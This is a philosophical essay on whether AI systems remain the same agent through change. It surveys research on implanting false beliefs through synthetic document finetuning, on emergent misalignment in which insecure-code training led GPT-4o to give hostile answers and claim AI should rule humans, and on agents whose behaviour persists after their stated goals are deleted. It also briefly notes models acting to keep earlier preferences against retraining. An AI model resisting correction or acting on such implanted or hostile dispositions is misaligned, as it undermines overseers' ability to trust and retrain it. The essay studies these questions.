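In *The Narrative Continuity Test*, Natangelo (2025) asks whether an AI system remains the same interlocutor and gives five necessary conditions: memory for what matters, persistent goals, self-correction, a stable style and stable opinions, and a continuing role. For example, an assistant told about a food allergy in the first conversation should account for it when planning meals in the fifth. Natangelo allows goals to change if the system acknowledges the revision and records it as a new commitment, so how a goal changes matters as well as whether it does, as with the two pacifists. He thinks current language models fail the test because they keep no state of their own between calls.

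*Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026) reports a small experiment that resembles Goertzel's deletion test. A language-model agent started with a self-description that called for care and openness about uncertainty. Tallam replaced this with one that favoured quick, decisive advice, and let the agent accumulate memories of users who wanted speed. He then restored the careful description but kept the memories. Another model scored the agent's answers to five difficult requests, such as what to do about a suspicious payment.

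| Condition | Decisive style (1–7) | Match with current self-description (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Careful description, no memories | 2.0 | 7.0 |
| Decisive description, no memories | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Decisive description, with memories | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Careful description restored, memories kept | 5.4 | 3.6 |

The score rose by 5.0 points, and 3.4 of them (68%) remained after Tallam restored the old description. The agent scored 0.32 on Perrier and Bennett's proposed recovery scale, where 1 is a complete return to the starting state.

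Deleting the statement of a goal did not remove the behaviour. This isn't quite possession, because the decisive style persisted in the memories and nobody observed it fade and grow back. The memories also contained requests such as "please remember that for this team, speed and momentum matter". An agent that acts on such a request may just be doing what its users asked, whatever its own description says. Having the agent accumulate the same memories under the careful description would have helped to separate these explanations. Tallam calls the evidence preliminary, and it comes from one family of models.

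### Implanting a belief

Researchers can also change what a model believes, and they have tested how deep the change goes. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false facts, usually one at a time, in a model with 70 billion weights. Their most successful method was synthetic document finetuning, in which a language model wrote news articles, textbook passages and other documents set in a world where the false fact is true. They then trained the target model on 40,000 of these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

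One false fact was that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. To see whether the model would use this belief as well as repeat it, the researchers asked it to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial kitchens, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. They also challenged the belief by telling the model that its recent training had included something false, or by having another model argue against the belief for four turns.

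After training on the documents, the model generally used plausible false facts in such tasks and defended them in argument. A separate model with an implanted fact about cakes could mention the usual advice of 350°F in its reasoning and still settle on 450°F. Prompting also changed the model's behavior, but the change often disappeared when someone challenged it. Directly editing particular associations in the weights consistently worked poorly.

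The documents were less successful at implanting claims that contradicted basic knowledge. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Slocum and colleagues also looked for a pattern in a smaller model's internal activity that would distinguish implanted falsehoods from truths. They could detect most of the falsehoods this way, but missed the most plausible ones, including three of five false claims about recent events.

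This is roughly what we would expect if beliefs form a web, as Quine thought. A belief about a golfer's decision in 2022 can change without disturbing many others, while a new law of gravity conflicts with beliefs about orbits, tides and much of engineering. But the experiments sorted facts by plausibility, which is not quite the same as how much depends on them. The experiments also involved factual beliefs, and Slocum and colleagues note that implanting values or whole belief systems may be different.

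Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to make a single model believe whatever fact appears in a marked field of its prompt. They trained a smaller model on documents about thousands of false facts, with each document's fact placed in that field, then tested it on facts it had never seen. On simple questions, the original model acted on the fact without mentioning its source 9% of the time, compared with 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000.

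On some tests, this model behaved much like one with a permanently implanted belief, although it gave way much more easily in argument. But it was also trained to answer as before when the field was empty. In Goertzel's terms, the fact was only stored. A model can therefore seem to hold a belief quite deeply when the belief depends on one line that anyone could delete, and asking more questions with the line still there might not reveal this.

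### Small changes with broad effects

Permanently implanting a false belief also impaired a more general ability. Sutradhar and Roger found that models trained on documents about one false fact became worse at telling real things from invented ones, even though the fact could be fairly minor.

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with security flaws without mentioning them. The examples contained nothing about ethics or politics. On selected questions unrelated to programming, the trained model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, and sometimes said that AI should rule over humans. The original model gave almost no such answers.

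In a comparison, the assistant supplied the same insecure code, but the user had asked for it for a computer security class. Training on these examples did not have the broad effect. The original training apparently spread something closer to a willingness to harm the user than to a habit of writing bad code. If so, it changed a core feature of the model's character through examples that looked peripheral.

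People draw similar conclusions about each other. If Ruth found that her accountant had secretly left an error in her tax return for his own benefit, she would stop trusting him with her house keys too. But the model's single habit seems to have produced its wider character, as well as being evidence of it.

It is less clear that the training produced a new agent. Most answers to those selected questions were still not hostile. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also found that the effect is uneven across questions, and that a model's internal activity before narrow training could help predict its scores afterwards. The resulting character therefore seems to depend partly on what the model was like before. That fits a modified agent better than a new one, though a new agent could also inherit much from the one it replaced.

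### Stable values and accepting correction

After reading these results, a developer might want a model whose values small changes cannot disturb, but that would make the objection to Goertzel more pressing. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tries to provide for both stability and correction in its constitution for Claude, a long document published in January 2026 that describes the character the company hopes Claude will have.

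Anthropic wants Claude to have a settled sense of its own values, and to keep to them when a user tries to weaken them through role-play or persistent pressure. It also asks Claude not to undermine legitimate human efforts to oversee, retrain or stop it. Claude may disagree openly and may refuse to help with something it thinks is wrong, but it should not lie, sabotage the work or try to escape to prevent correction. Anthropic asks this because training is imperfect and a model could have bad values without realizing it.

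These requests are compatible if Claude values accepting correction. Its present values would then favour letting the right people change it, as with Giang's wish to value frivolity more. Some models have nevertheless acted to keep preferences from earlier training.

The difficult part is recognising who has the right to change the system. The same line of text setting the drivers' nine-hour limit is a correction if it comes from the wholesaler's engineer and tampering if it comes from a competitor who has stolen her password. Careless retraining might also make the system less willing to accept the next correction, if narrow training can shift a character as broadly as Betley and colleagues found.

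Models may also change their guiding documents themselves. In *What Happens When AI Aligns Itself?*, Naam (2026) let models edit the document that defined their principles, and reports that every model he tested added rules to make itself more honest and protect people more carefully. These edits are encouraging, but a better document may not mean that the model has a better character, since Tallam's agent shows that an agent's behaviour need not match its current description.

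### What behaviour leaves open

Behaviour alone does not show whether a model believes an implanted fact or has only learned to act as if it did. Sutradhar and Roger use "believes" to mean only that the model behaves as if it believes the fact, but they also examined its internal activity and found little sign that it was treating the fact as false. Such evidence can help determine whether the model believes the fact, but it is less useful for determining whether the model is numerically the same agent after the change.

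Suppose the wholesaler makes an exact copy of its language-model agent and runs both. Each will pass any test of character or memory that the other passes, but they are still two systems, like Parfit's two identical white billiard balls. Passing such a test therefore cannot show that a system is the very one that passed it last week, unless we have already decided that the agent is something the copies share, such as their weights or character.

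Suppose an agent that makes bookings has a stored goal of minimizing cost. An engineer deletes the goal at noon, and by one o'clock the agent has rebuilt it from its notes. If the stored goal made it the agent it was, that agent ceased to exist at noon, and either it came back an hour later or a new agent took its place. If what mattered was its tendency to rebuild the goal, the same agent existed throughout. Even a complete record of the bookings it made during that hour would not show the engineer which description was true.
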